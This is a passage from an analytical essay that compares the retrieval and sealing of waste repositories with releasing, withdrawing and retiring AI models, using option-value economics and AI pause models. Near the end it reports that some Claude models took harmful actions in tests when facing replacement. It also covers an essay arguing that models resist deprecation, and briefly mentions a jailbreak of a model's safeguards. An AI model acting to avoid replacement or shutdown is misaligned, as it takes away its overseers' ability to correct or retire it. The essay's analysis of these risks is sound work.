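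Sealing also leaves a risk of pollution. Modelling for the operator suggests that polluted brine could reach the Alsace aquifer in about a thousand years, and the court accepted that the risk is real. The barriers are meant to delay and limit the pollution.

### Neglect, delay or the salt itself

Opponents argue that removal became impossible because of how the state and the operator ran the site. The environmental association Alsace Nature and several residents told the court that the operator had neglected the mine from 1999 to 2014, and again from 2017. They argued that the partial removal had shown crews could do the work safely even in damaged blocks. They also wanted the court to order repairs to the galleries, with a penalty of €6.8 million for every quarter of delay.

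In *Stocamine : la CFDT demande la prise en charge des mineurs de fond*, the mining and metalworkers' union FGMM-CFDT, which supports removing the waste, asks how many tonnes crews could have brought up if they had carried on.

The court accepted much of the complaint about upkeep, finding no evidence that the company had regularly and properly done the work needed to keep the storage reversible, although the 1997 permit required it. It called this regrettable but irrelevant to the case, because it had to judge the 2023 order by the mine's present condition, regardless of who was to blame.

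The operator attributes the damage to the natural creep of the salt. That is compatible with the neglect the court described, because salt creeps even in a well-kept mine, and maintenance slows the consequences. It is unclear how many more years good maintenance would have added. The opponents' lawsuits also took up time, although in the latest one they asked for maintenance in the meantime.

It is also uncertain whether full removal would have been worthwhile. The Cour des comptes says that it was still conceivable in the 2010s, but that studies over some twenty years found no environmental benefit compared with sealing. If those studies are right, the delay deprived people in Alsace of a choice more than it reduced their safety. They wanted that choice, since 98% of participants in the public inquiry opposed the plan to leave the waste there.

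In November 2025 three appeals against the ruling were pending in Nancy, and an application was before the European Court of Human Rights, according to DREAL Grand Est's *Commission de suivi de site du 20 novembre 2025* (2025), a presentation to the committee that monitors the site. Work has continued, and DREAL Grand Est's *Commission de suivi de site du 02 juillet 2026* (2026) lists eight of the twelve planned barriers as finished. It mentions no ruling on the appeals. If the appellants win after crews have finished the sealing, there may be no practical way to reach the waste.

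### The right to retrieve and the ability to do it

An option to retrieve is formal if a law or permit allows or requires someone to take the waste out. It is usable if crews could do so at acceptable risk and had somewhere to put the waste. StocaMine had a formal option from the start. The original thirty-year permit would have run until 2027, but by 2023 the option was no longer usable. At Asse II, retrieval became a formal duty decades after the last drum arrived, and BGE is now trying to build the ability to carry it out.

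A legal right can affect what happens underground only if someone enforces it in time. StocaMine's permit required upkeep of the galleries, but once they had deteriorated, opponents had no remedy for the breach. At Asse II, the legal duty has at least forced the government to keep paying for retrieval preparations. An AI developer could similarly keep the right to switch off a model after doing so has become very costly.

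People know about these mines because they went wrong, so neither case shows how often retrieval would fail in repositories generally, or what it would cost. Both are in salt and rely on shafts or chambers from earlier mining. Asse II holds damp, mixed waste from an earlier era of regulation, and StocaMine holds chemicals, some of them in large sacks. Andra, by contrast, is designing Cigéo's packages for retrieval. The partial removal at StocaMine is somewhat encouraging, since crews finished it without a serious accident despite sagging roofs and crushed sacks.

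The cases are better evidence of what the ability to retrieve uses up, and much of that has little to do with salt.

Retrieval needs access that is safe for people to use. StocaMine's Joseph shaft dates from 1911–1912, and its iron lining is badly corroded. Mining safety requires two ways in, so closing the shaft for repairs would stop maintenance of the galleries. The court accepted that miners could not safely return afterwards. The regional government of Alsace asked for the sealed waste to remain retrievable for a hundred years. The court refused, partly because keeping a way in would seriously weaken the seals.

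Asse II also needs constant maintenance. BGE looks after more than twelve kilometres of tunnels and drills about 7,000 metres of boreholes a year. A chamber that had held the brine tanks for about thirty years began to crack, so BGE had to build a replacement elsewhere in the mine.

Poor records slow retrieval work. At StocaMine, the court found that nobody could be certain exactly what waste was underground or whether staff had followed the rules for accepting it, which also leaves doubt about how toxic the brine will be. At Asse II, miners drilled a hole about 117 metres long to look into one chamber, and found its ceiling lower than expected. In 2019, BGE bought the air filter needed to inspect another chamber, but it could not put a camera inside until November 2025.

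Funding has to continue even in years when nobody retrieves anything. The French state gives StocaMine's parent company about €25 million a year, and the Cour des comptes estimates that the delays since 2014 have added €226 million to the cost of winding it up. The auditors also warn that the necessary skills are disappearing, which a larger budget may not fix.

Finally, someone has to decide to retrieve the waste while there is still time. An official who asked in 2018 or 2020 whether crews could still remove StocaMine's waste would have heard that they could, but it would have been more useful to ask how soon they had to start.

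## What an option to stop is worth

Keeping StocaMine's waste retrievable would have meant paying for upkeep every year, perhaps for a retrieval that never happened. Whether that spending makes sense depends on what the ability to retrieve the waste is worth before anyone uses it. Economists worked out how to estimate this kind of value in the 1970s, while studying decisions about forests and roads. Most of their reasoning also applies to releasing AI models, though this is an inference.

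### The argument of 1974

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked how a planner should decide whether to destroy something that nobody can restore. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument in its simplest form. Someone has to decide whether to preserve or develop a tract of land, first now and then again in a later period. The argument needs three premises:

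- The planner is uncertain how much each use of the land will be worth later.
- Development is irreversible. The planner can still develop preserved land later, but cannot restore developed land.
- The planner will learn which use is better before making the second decision.

If all three hold, a planner who uses only today's averages will undervalue preservation. Preserving is worth more if new information will arrive later, because the planner can then choose the better use. The prospect of that information doesn't change the expected value of developing now, because the planner could no longer act on it.

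Quasi-option value is the amount that this adds to the value of preserving:

quasi-option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

"Preserve" and "develop" stand for the later benefits of each use, and E means the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The first term is the average benefit if the planner learns the facts before picking the better use, and the second is the average benefit if the planner has to pick whichever use looks better on average. The difference can't be negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. It is zero if no possible news would change the decision.

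In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe this value as the correction for a common shortcut, replacing every uncertain quantity with its average. They compare the correction to a tax on development, set just high enough to make a planner who takes the shortcut decide correctly. An analyst who includes the later choice from the start doesn't need the correction, and adding it would count the same benefit twice.

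An irreversible choice can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the planner should then weigh against the costs in the usual way. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) points out that Arrow and Fisher also accepted that the idea could apply outside environmental economics.

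Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies the 1974 argument to irreversible decisions that people make on computers, such as publishing a court sentence or executing a trade. Li argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value will tend to commit too early. That follows only if the systems ignore their own later choices when calculating expected value. The 1974 argument is itself about expected value, and it shows that averaging over possible outcomes before accounting for later choices is a mistake.

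### An invented example

Suppose a developer believes its new model is benign with probability 0.9 and harmful with probability 0.1. The developer can publish the weights or host the model. The numbers here are invented, and benefits and harms to everyone are measured in arbitrary units.

| | If benign | If harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | +10 | −50 | +4 |
| Hosted, never withdrawn | +8 | −50 | +2.2 |
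| Hosted, withdrawn if harmful | +8 | −10 | +6.2 |

Open release does more good if the model is benign, because more people can use and adapt it. If the model is harmful and the developer hosts it, the developer discovers the harm in time to withdraw the model, which limits the loss to 10.

A planner who ignores the chance to withdraw values hosting at +2.2 and wrongly prefers open release. A planner who takes it into account values hosting at +6.2. The difference of 4 is the quasi-option value. (Strictly, this assumes that withdrawing the model without any new information would be a worse plan than leaving it up. That is true as long as a benign model that the developer withdraws early is worth less than about 3.5.)

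By hosting the model, the developer gives up 2 units if it is benign and saves 40 if it is harmful. On average, the developer gives up 1.8 units and saves 4, for a net gain of 2.2.

Open release can be worth more than hosting if harm is less likely. With a one-in-fifty chance that the model is harmful, open release would be worth 8.8 and hosting about 7.6, even though withdrawal always works. The two are equal when the chance of harm is about one in 21. A supporter of open release can therefore accept the argument but think that harm is less likely, or that openness does more good, than the example assumes. However, the example leaves out the option of hosting a model first and publishing its weights once it has proved benign, which could make hosting more attractive.

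### Two other kinds of option value

Environmental economists also use "option value" for something that depends on people's dislike of risk. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines this option value as the difference between what people would pay for something in an uncertain world and the net benefit they expect from it on average. It can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value doesn't require a dislike of risk. The example uses only averages, so even a developer indifferent to risk should host the model. A developer who especially feared the loss of 50 would have another reason to do so.

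The other kind of option value comes from finance. In a 1994 book, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck valued a firm's option to postpone an investment it could not recover. A factory may look profitable today, but the firm may do better by waiting a year to see where prices go. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what the firm gains from being able to wait, compared with having to decide now or never.

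Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how this differs from quasi-option value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the planner holds back. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of holding back, given that the planner will learn. In the example, the best plan with the option is hosting, worth 6.2, and the best plan without it is open release, worth 4. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is therefore 2.2. (It is a coincidence that hosting without withdrawal is also worth 2.2.)

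Fisher argued that the two values are formally equivalent. But Fisher's proof cancels terms that are equal only if the planner would hold back even if they expected to learn nothing. In the example the planner would not, so the two values differ by 1.8, the price of hosting.

The OECD chapter uses the name "quasi-option value" for the smaller figure, which adds to the confusion. Both figures are useful. The larger measures how badly a careless planner undervalues hosting, and the smaller measures how much better off everyone is because the developer can host the model and withdraw it.

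### When withdrawal may fail or cost too much

Suppose that withdrawal works with probability q instead of always, and that a failed withdrawal leaves the full loss of 50. Hosting is then worth 2.2 + 4q, and it beats open release only if q is above 0.45. q would be lower if other people had copies of the weights, and it can also fall with time, as it did at StocaMine.

Now suppose that withdrawal always works but causes a loss, D, perhaps because people have come to depend on the model. The loss occurs only if the model is harmful, so hosting is worth 6.2 − 0.1D. It beats open release only if D is below 22.

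Once the model has proved harmful in use, however, a rational owner would withdraw it at any cost up to 40, because withdrawal avoids a further loss of 40. If D is between 22 and 40, the owner should therefore use the option even though it was not worth buying. The gap between the two limits is the price of hosting divided by the chance of needing to withdraw, here 1.8 / 0.1 = 18, so for a given price the gap widens as harm becomes rarer.

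The two problems also make each other worse. If the withdrawal cost D arises only when a withdrawal succeeds, hosting beats open release only when q × (40 − D) is more than 18. Withdrawal therefore has to work more than 60% of the time if D is 10, and more than 90% of the time if D is 20. A developer could be fairly good at withdrawing models, and keep D fairly low, and still do better with open release.

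### Whether the news arrives in time

The third premise of the 1974 argument is that the planner learns something before the next decision. The OECD chapter points out that there is nothing to gain by delaying if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

The developer of a hosted model also has to learn about the harm before most of it happens, and q in the example can include the chance of this. If the developer notices the harm in time in only half of cases, and can then switch the model off in nine cases out of ten, q is 0.45 and hosting is worth no more than open release. Such a developer might gain more from better monitoring than from a more reliable way to switch the model off.

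#### Learning by going ahead

In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman raised a harder problem: people may be able to learn about a project only by going ahead with it. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for doing at least part of the project. Their example was oil off the coast of California, where a company cannot know how much there is until it drills exploratory wells. They thought such cases were unusual among projects that harm the environment, since biologists can study the plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down.

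AI models seem to fall in between, because testing before release reveals some problems and wide use reveals others. This is a reason to release the model in some form, but not a reason to publish the weights instead of hosting it, unless hosting would fail to reveal the harm.

Fisher and Hanemann add that the right amount of development depends on how quickly information accumulates. If the first few wells provide nearly all the information, there is no need to drill the rest until those results are available. A developer could likewise start with a small hosted release, although some harms may appear only at large scale.

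#### Pilots

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice, in which a firm can deploy an AI system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. Full deployment earns money immediately, but the firm cannot recover the cost, and the installed system may benefit from only part of later progress in AI. A pilot costs something and earns nothing at first, but the firm builds skills that it can use later. A firm that waits spends nothing but doesn't build those skills.

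A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds add more to the expected value of the later decision than the pilot costs. In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, where the installed system captures only 20% of later progress, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the system captured 80%, full deployment would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice.

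Greater uncertainty about future AI makes piloting and waiting more valuable, because a firm can still decline to deploy if things go badly. The value of full deployment depends only on the average outcome. Faster expected progress can also lead firms to postpone full deployment if the system they could install today would soon be out of date.

A small hosted release is roughly a pilot in this sense. Tewari's condition suggests judging it by how much it improves the next decision, so a trial with a few friendly testers might not be worth much. But Tewari fixes in advance how much skill a pilot will add and leaves out the possibility that it shows the whole project is a bad idea, which is the most important thing a pilot could reveal for AI safety. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software.

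### Delay can be irreversible too

The 1974 argument is about keeping a choice open, but doing so can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could not recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, which may also be irreversible.

Some of the benefits given up by hosting an AI model might be lives that open release would have saved, and a later release would not bring those people back. The calculation can include such losses, and they can change its result. If hosting a benign model were worth +5 instead of +8, hosting would be worth 3.5 on average and open release would be the better choice.

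Economists have also looked for cases where the general argument for holding back fails. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the argument holds more widely than people had recognised. One exception is when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

#### Losing a lead

A delay can also permanently lose a lead over a rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a one-sided American moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They use game theory to examine whether a pause could still be in a country's own interest.

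In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider a loss of control bad enough, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. If they consider it less bad and are nearly level, both race. In other cases, each state would pause if it could trust the other to do so, and in others still, the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing.

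So the disadvantage of delay depends partly on what the rival does and on how each government judges the risk. Roussel and colleagues think governments and the public are taking the risk more seriously, which would make a joint pause more likely. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

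Tewari accounts for competition between firms by subtracting the cost of entering the market late from the value of waiting or piloting. This makes early deployment more attractive, but Tewari does not model how competitors would respond.

#### When a month of delay is worth most

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the rival as a limit on how long a delay can last. The paper examines proposals to slow AI development that promise to cap both the length of the delay and the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The limit on delay is 12 months, roughly the time that the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leading developers stopped.

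Gan's scenario covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Those figures are also the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of only 5 to 10% for the chance of catastrophe.

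A laboratory in this model divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Running the current model is dangerous, and so is advancing to a stronger one. A pause removes the danger of advancing, but the current model stays in use. In the simplest case, the value of a pause is:

value of a month = (safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still

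At the start of the period, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, and the current model is still fairly safe. A month's pause at that point is worth 0.117 on Gan's scale, where a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a danger of 1.386. The value then declines and is negative after about month 16. By then the model in use is very dangerous, and little development remains for safety research to make safer.

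This favours pausing early. But later pauses can be better if safety researchers learn more from stronger models, or if what they learn from weak ones soon goes out of date. Gan compares 12-month pauses during which the laboratory moves computing power from capability research to safety research:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that remains useful | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe |
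|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Neither change alone makes much difference to the best date. Even with both, starting the pause in month 9.2 instead of immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe only from about 30% to 27%. At least until the last few months, the timing of the pause matters less here than whether it happens at all.

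A cap on monthly risk can change the best date again. With both changes and a cap of about 15% a month, a 12-month pause works only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, the knowledge is too weak or out of date to protect the final models, and after that the laboratory has already exceeded the cap.

#### Slowing down without learning

Slowing development can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research produces nothing. Gan examines a rule that reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, which leaves less for capability research. When safety research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer running each dangerous model.

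An early 12-month pause would still reduce the chance by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later moves through the most dangerous stages faster. Gan assumes that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed. If danger rises faster than speed, the pause could increase the risk.

The productivity of safety research also determines whether a regulator can meet both the cap and the deadline. Gan's main scenario sets the cap at about 5% a month. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Even if all computing power went to safety, reducing the danger to the cap would take at least 17.2 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

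At 0.69 times that productivity, at least one policy can. The laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then develops its models at the originally planned pace. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of the service over five years. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work. Nobody knows which of these cases applies, because the productivity of safety research hasn't been measured.

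Gan's model omits the rival, so it shows what a laboratory could do with a year's lead but not how the rival would react. Gan also studies pauses before developers build stronger models, not the withdrawal of a model already in use. But the formula for the value of a month is more general. It also applies, for example, to the debate over leaving a repository's galleries open, where what monitoring may reveal has to outweigh the longer exposure.

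*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers a regulator who does not know how a developer will learn about a technology's dangers. The regulator limits how far the technology may scale in each period, based on how far it has already scaled. The developer can always go slower. The paper proves that when the developer slows down after learning something worrying, the regulator does at least as well as by controlling the pace directly. But the limit cannot undo a step the developer has already taken.

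### Whether anyone would stop

In the worked example, the developer withdraws the model whenever that is rational. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that organisations behave like this. They were responding to management researchers who treated many kinds of staged investment as options. Spreading an investment over several payments limits the loss only if the firm stops paying when the results are bad.

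The holder of a financial option can see its market value but can't influence it, and must decide by a fixed date whether to exercise it. Adner and Levinthal call this "wait and see". They call developing a new product "act and see", because the firm's own work changes the product's prospects. A failure shows only that this version failed with these customers. Since the firm can always try a new version or a different market, it can prove that a project has succeeded but never that it is hopeless.

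Often there is no deadline for deciding whether to stop. Adner and Levinthal ask whether a drug company that starts a project on Monday really decides on Tuesday to continue it. Project managers also tend to disagree with the executives above them about when to stop, and both may be reluctant to write off what they have already spent.

AI developers seem likely to have the same difficulty. If a hosted model causes harm, the developer can usually retrain it, add a filter or restrict a feature. Each repair may be reasonable, and the failure of one does not prove that the next will fail. The model could therefore stay in use through many repairs without anyone deciding that it should.

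Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set the project's scope, deadline and stopping criteria in advance. Tewari similarly recommends that firms specify what would turn a pilot into full deployment and what would end it. Repository hold points have the same purpose. However, a firm that follows strict criteria may abandon a failed project that has led to an unexpected, valuable discovery. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), a reply to their critics, Adner and Levinthal insisted that this is a real sacrifice and not just a problem of implementation. An AI developer with strict criteria would sometimes withdraw a model that one more repair would have fixed.

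Criteria may not be enough if the developer has little reason to follow them. Suppose that withdrawal costs 15, all of it in the developer's lost business, and that the developer bears only a quarter of the harm the model causes. A planner who counts everyone's losses would value hosting at 4.7 and prefer it to open release. But withdrawal would save the developer only 10, less than the 15 it would lose, so the developer leaves the harmful model running. Hosting is then worth only 2.2, and open release is the better choice unless someone else can order the withdrawal.

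## Which AI decisions correspond to emplacement, retrieval and sealing

The invented example gave the developer two choices, to host a model or to publish its weights. Real releases often proceed in steps, as repository projects do, and the developer can usually undo a little less after each one. This suggests a comparison with the NEA's retrievability scale, though the comparison is an inference from two separate literatures. It holds for the effort needed to reverse a step, but not for safety.

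### Release in stages

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. The first level is fully closed, so only the developer can use the model. The next four are gradual release, hosted access through a website or app, access through an API (an interface that lets customers' own software call the model), and downloadable weights. The last is full openness, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study and audit, and they concentrate power less, but the developer has less control over the risks.

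Gradual release is the release level most like a repository programme. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. During that time it studied the model, partly with outside partners. A repository's observation period has much the same purpose. But a hold point also needs a named reviewer and criteria set beforehand, and Solaiman found no standards body for AI releases and no standard length for a stage.

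*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) raises a related problem with "structured access", Shevlane's term for offering a model only through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. As with staged release, developers make this decision about their own products. The paper proposes that regulators run the tiers of access instead.

On the single question of how hard it is to go back, the stages line up with the retrievability scale roughly as follows.

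| Who has access | Nearest stage of the scale | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | 1. In storage | All access |
| Vetted partners, over a network | 2. In an open disposal cell | Any partner's access, or everyone's |
| The public, over a network | 3. In a sealed cell | Any user's access, or everyone's, but users need time to prepare |
| Partners or customers who run copies themselves | 4. In a sealed zone | Only what those running the copies will switch off |
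| Anyone, because the weights are open | None | Only the developer's own copy of the file |

At every stage, people keep whatever they have already made with the model, so access is all that the developer can take back.

The match is loose for general hosted access. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that a developer can identify API users, limit how much they use the model and block them at any time. Cutting off a million users takes little more engineering than cutting off ten. The extra effort falls mostly on the users, who have to move their work elsewhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore promises on its *Model deprecations* page to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Scale does make it harder for the developer to notice misuse.

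When other people run copies of a model, the developer is no longer the only one who decides when to withdraw it. Amazon and Google operate some Claude services and set their own retirement dates, so a model could remain available there after Anthropic has retired it. Those dates are for routine retirement, and cloud partners may well act faster in an emergency. Customers who download the weights under restrictions are harder to control. According to Solaiman, the developer cannot fully monitor whether they pass the file on, although the restrictions make this somewhat harder to do.

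Open weights have no counterpart on the scale, because even in its last stage the waste is still in roughly one place.

Repository stages also follow one another slowly. Each makes retrieval somewhat harder, and no single lapse could move a waste package from an open cell to a closed repository. A model loses most of its retrievability in one step, when its weights leave machines that the developer controls, and this can happen by accident. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by hosting it, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

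#### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic has recently released its most capable models in stages. It first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

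One underlying model was therefore at two stages of access at once. Each package in a repository is at only one stage, even when the repository as a whole is at several. A model can be at every stage at once, and the most open stage limits what the developer can take back. If someone published the weights behind Mythos 5, Anthropic's control over Fable 5 would matter much less.

Vetted partners who test a version with few safeguards can learn what the model is able to do, but not how well the public version's safeguards will hold. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model's suspension for nearly three weeks.

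### Burial contains and deployment releases

On the retrievability scale, passive safety increases at each stage and the need for active control decreases. In AI deployment, each wider stage of access instead removes a form of containment, starting with the restriction to staff, then the vetting of users, and finally the servers on which the developer can watch and refuse requests. The need for active control generally grows with the number of users, but once the weights are open, the developer has lost most of its means of exercising that control.

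Emplacement and deployment are alike in that people may come to regret them, but they have opposite effects on safety, and so does reversing them. Retrieval brings dangerous packages out through their barriers and towards workers, whereas withdrawing a model returns it to a state in which few people can use it.

The main objections to retrieving waste are therefore weaker for AI. Switching off a model exposes nobody to radiation, and the developer does not have to leave a barrier unfinished to keep that option open. Withdrawing a model can still harm people who need the service, but it is not usually dangerous in itself, so the ability to withdraw a model is more attractive than the ability to retrieve waste.

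One argument for retrievability, that it helps to get repositories built, is also weaker for AI. Nuclear waste already exists and has to be put somewhere. An undeployed model is already about as contained as it will ever be, so safety rarely requires releasing it. A developer can argue that being able to withdraw a model makes its release acceptable, but that argument then depends on the benefits of using the model.

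A developer can also delay creating the hazard. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic has put off the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in general release. Both reports draw on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A pause in release keeps a finished model contained, while a delay in training postpones creating the model at all. Waste managers do not have that option for fuel that reactors have already used.

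Containment inside a company is imperfect because staff use the model, sometimes for important work, and a thief could copy the weights. The first row of the table also resembles storage in this way, since the safety of stored waste depends on the people who run and guard the building.

#### A different way to match them

The reversal disappears if deployment corresponds to the reactor instead of the repository. A model in service is then like fuel in a reactor: useful, dangerous and in need of constant supervision. Retiring a model corresponds to storage and disposal, and bringing an old model back corresponds to retrieval.

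OpenAI phased out GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they preferred the older model and needed more time to move their work. In February 2026, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, but did not remove it from the API at that point (OpenAI, 2026).

This comparison is neater, but it is about recovering a model that people miss. The main reason for looking to repositories is to learn how to withdraw a model that is doing harm, and the comparison offers little guidance on that. It does help in deciding what counts as sealing.

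### Three candidates for sealing

Closing a repository makes retrieval harder, but planners accept this because closure also contains the waste better and ends the need for active control. Three decisions about AI models might seem to correspond to closure: publishing the weights, making a model a permanent part of essential services, and retiring it. The table lists retirement twice because it matters whether the developer keeps the weights.

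| Decision | Better containment? | No further need for active control? | Harder to go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing the weights | No | No, and the developer can no longer exercise much | Yes, almost completely |
| Permanent use in essential services | No | No | Yes, because of the disruption |
| Retiring a model and locking its weights away | Yes | Partly, since someone must guard the file | Slightly |
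| Retiring a model and deleting every copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the developer would have to train it again |

Reversing either of the first two AI decisions means withdrawing the model, while reversing either kind of retirement means returning it to service.

#### Publishing the weights

Open release looks most like sealing because it is final and the developer can walk away afterwards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". But a closed repository is supposed to be safe when its operator walks away. The NEA working group reasoned that it is too early to close a repository if a country still needs data from inside to be sure the repository is safe. A developer that publishes weights can no longer see most of how people use the model, whether or not it still needs that information.

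Openness may bring some safety, since outside researchers can find flaws that the developer missed. But this depends on people continuing to look for flaws and on users installing the corrections, so it still relies on active control.

The cost of running a large model provides a little passive containment. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that anyone who wanted to run the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on their own hardware needed at least eight high-end chips, costing about $200,000. That rules out most people without anyone having to supervise them. But small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 could already run on a personal computer, and compression techniques reduce the hardware a model needs, so this kind of barrier may last only a few years.

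#### Permanent use in essential services

Suppose a health service builds its records, appointments and emergency triage around one hosted model and intends to keep it indefinitely. Withdrawing the model becomes harder, as retrieving waste does after a repository is closed. But the model needs at least as much supervision as before, because more now depends on it. This is closer to Asse II than to a sealed repository, because the waste at Asse II is very hard to reach and crews still have to collect the brine every day.

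#### Retiring the model

Retiring a model is the AI decision closest to closing a repository. Users lose access, so the model can do less new harm, but bringing it back into use becomes harder.

If the developer deletes every copy, retirement has all three properties of closure. Deletion goes further than burial, though, because in Bergen's terms it removes the source of the problem rather than only containing it. It also ends the model's usefulness, so it cannot be the final stage of a deployment in the way that closure is the planned final stage of disposal.

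### Why developers keep retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that no other AI laboratory had promised as much.

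Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users find an older model especially useful even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers have much to learn from old models, particularly by comparing them with new ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic thinks a gentler retirement might make this less likely. Finally, and most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

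Storing a model's weights also costs little, while the cost of keeping models in service grows roughly in proportion to their number. So Anthropic continues to retire models but pays a small amount for the option to bring them back. The 1974 argument supports keeping such an option, because people may later learn that an old model is valuable, and nobody can recover deleted weights.

By the NEA's definitions, however, this is storage, not disposal, because Anthropic hopes to make its past models public again at some point. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to API users on request. It has not promised to do the same for other models.

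Some critics think that preserving the weights is not enough. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, which did not review the essay before publication, that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being taken out of service. Newer models show less aversion, but Fiora Starlight suspects this may reflect damage rather than contentment. The argument depends partly on how much a model's statements about itself reveal, and Anthropic acknowledges that context can bias the answers in its interviews with retiring models. If the critics are right, withdrawing a model does harm that has no parallel in waste management.

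Keeping old models can also make it easier to withdraw new ones. The NEA working group notes that, before closure, a regulator may require a repository to always have a safe position to return to if something goes wrong. For an AI developer, that position could be an older model that customers can use in the meantime. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, for example, it goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. But customers can't use an archived model until the developer loads it onto enough servers, so a fallback has to stay in service or be quick to restart.

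Preservation can also work against safety. Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic would have to guard that model's weights for as long as the company existed, and the commitment does not specify who would guard them afterwards.

### What could replace passive safety

A closed repository has to be safe without retrieval, and no decision that leaves a model in use gives it that kind of passive safety. Fable 5's safety, for example, depends on people and systems that keep working after release. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. This training is the safeguard most like a solid waste form, because it goes wherever the weights go. The company also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. It set them to block many requests that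 are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. It also analyses past use for signs of misuse.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards. It therefore tries to find and fix the serious ones before anyone can use them for harm. To do this, it must monitor continuously and be able to change or restrict the service. If it lost those abilities, much of its argument that the model is safe would no longer apply.

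#### Whether a hosted model needs it

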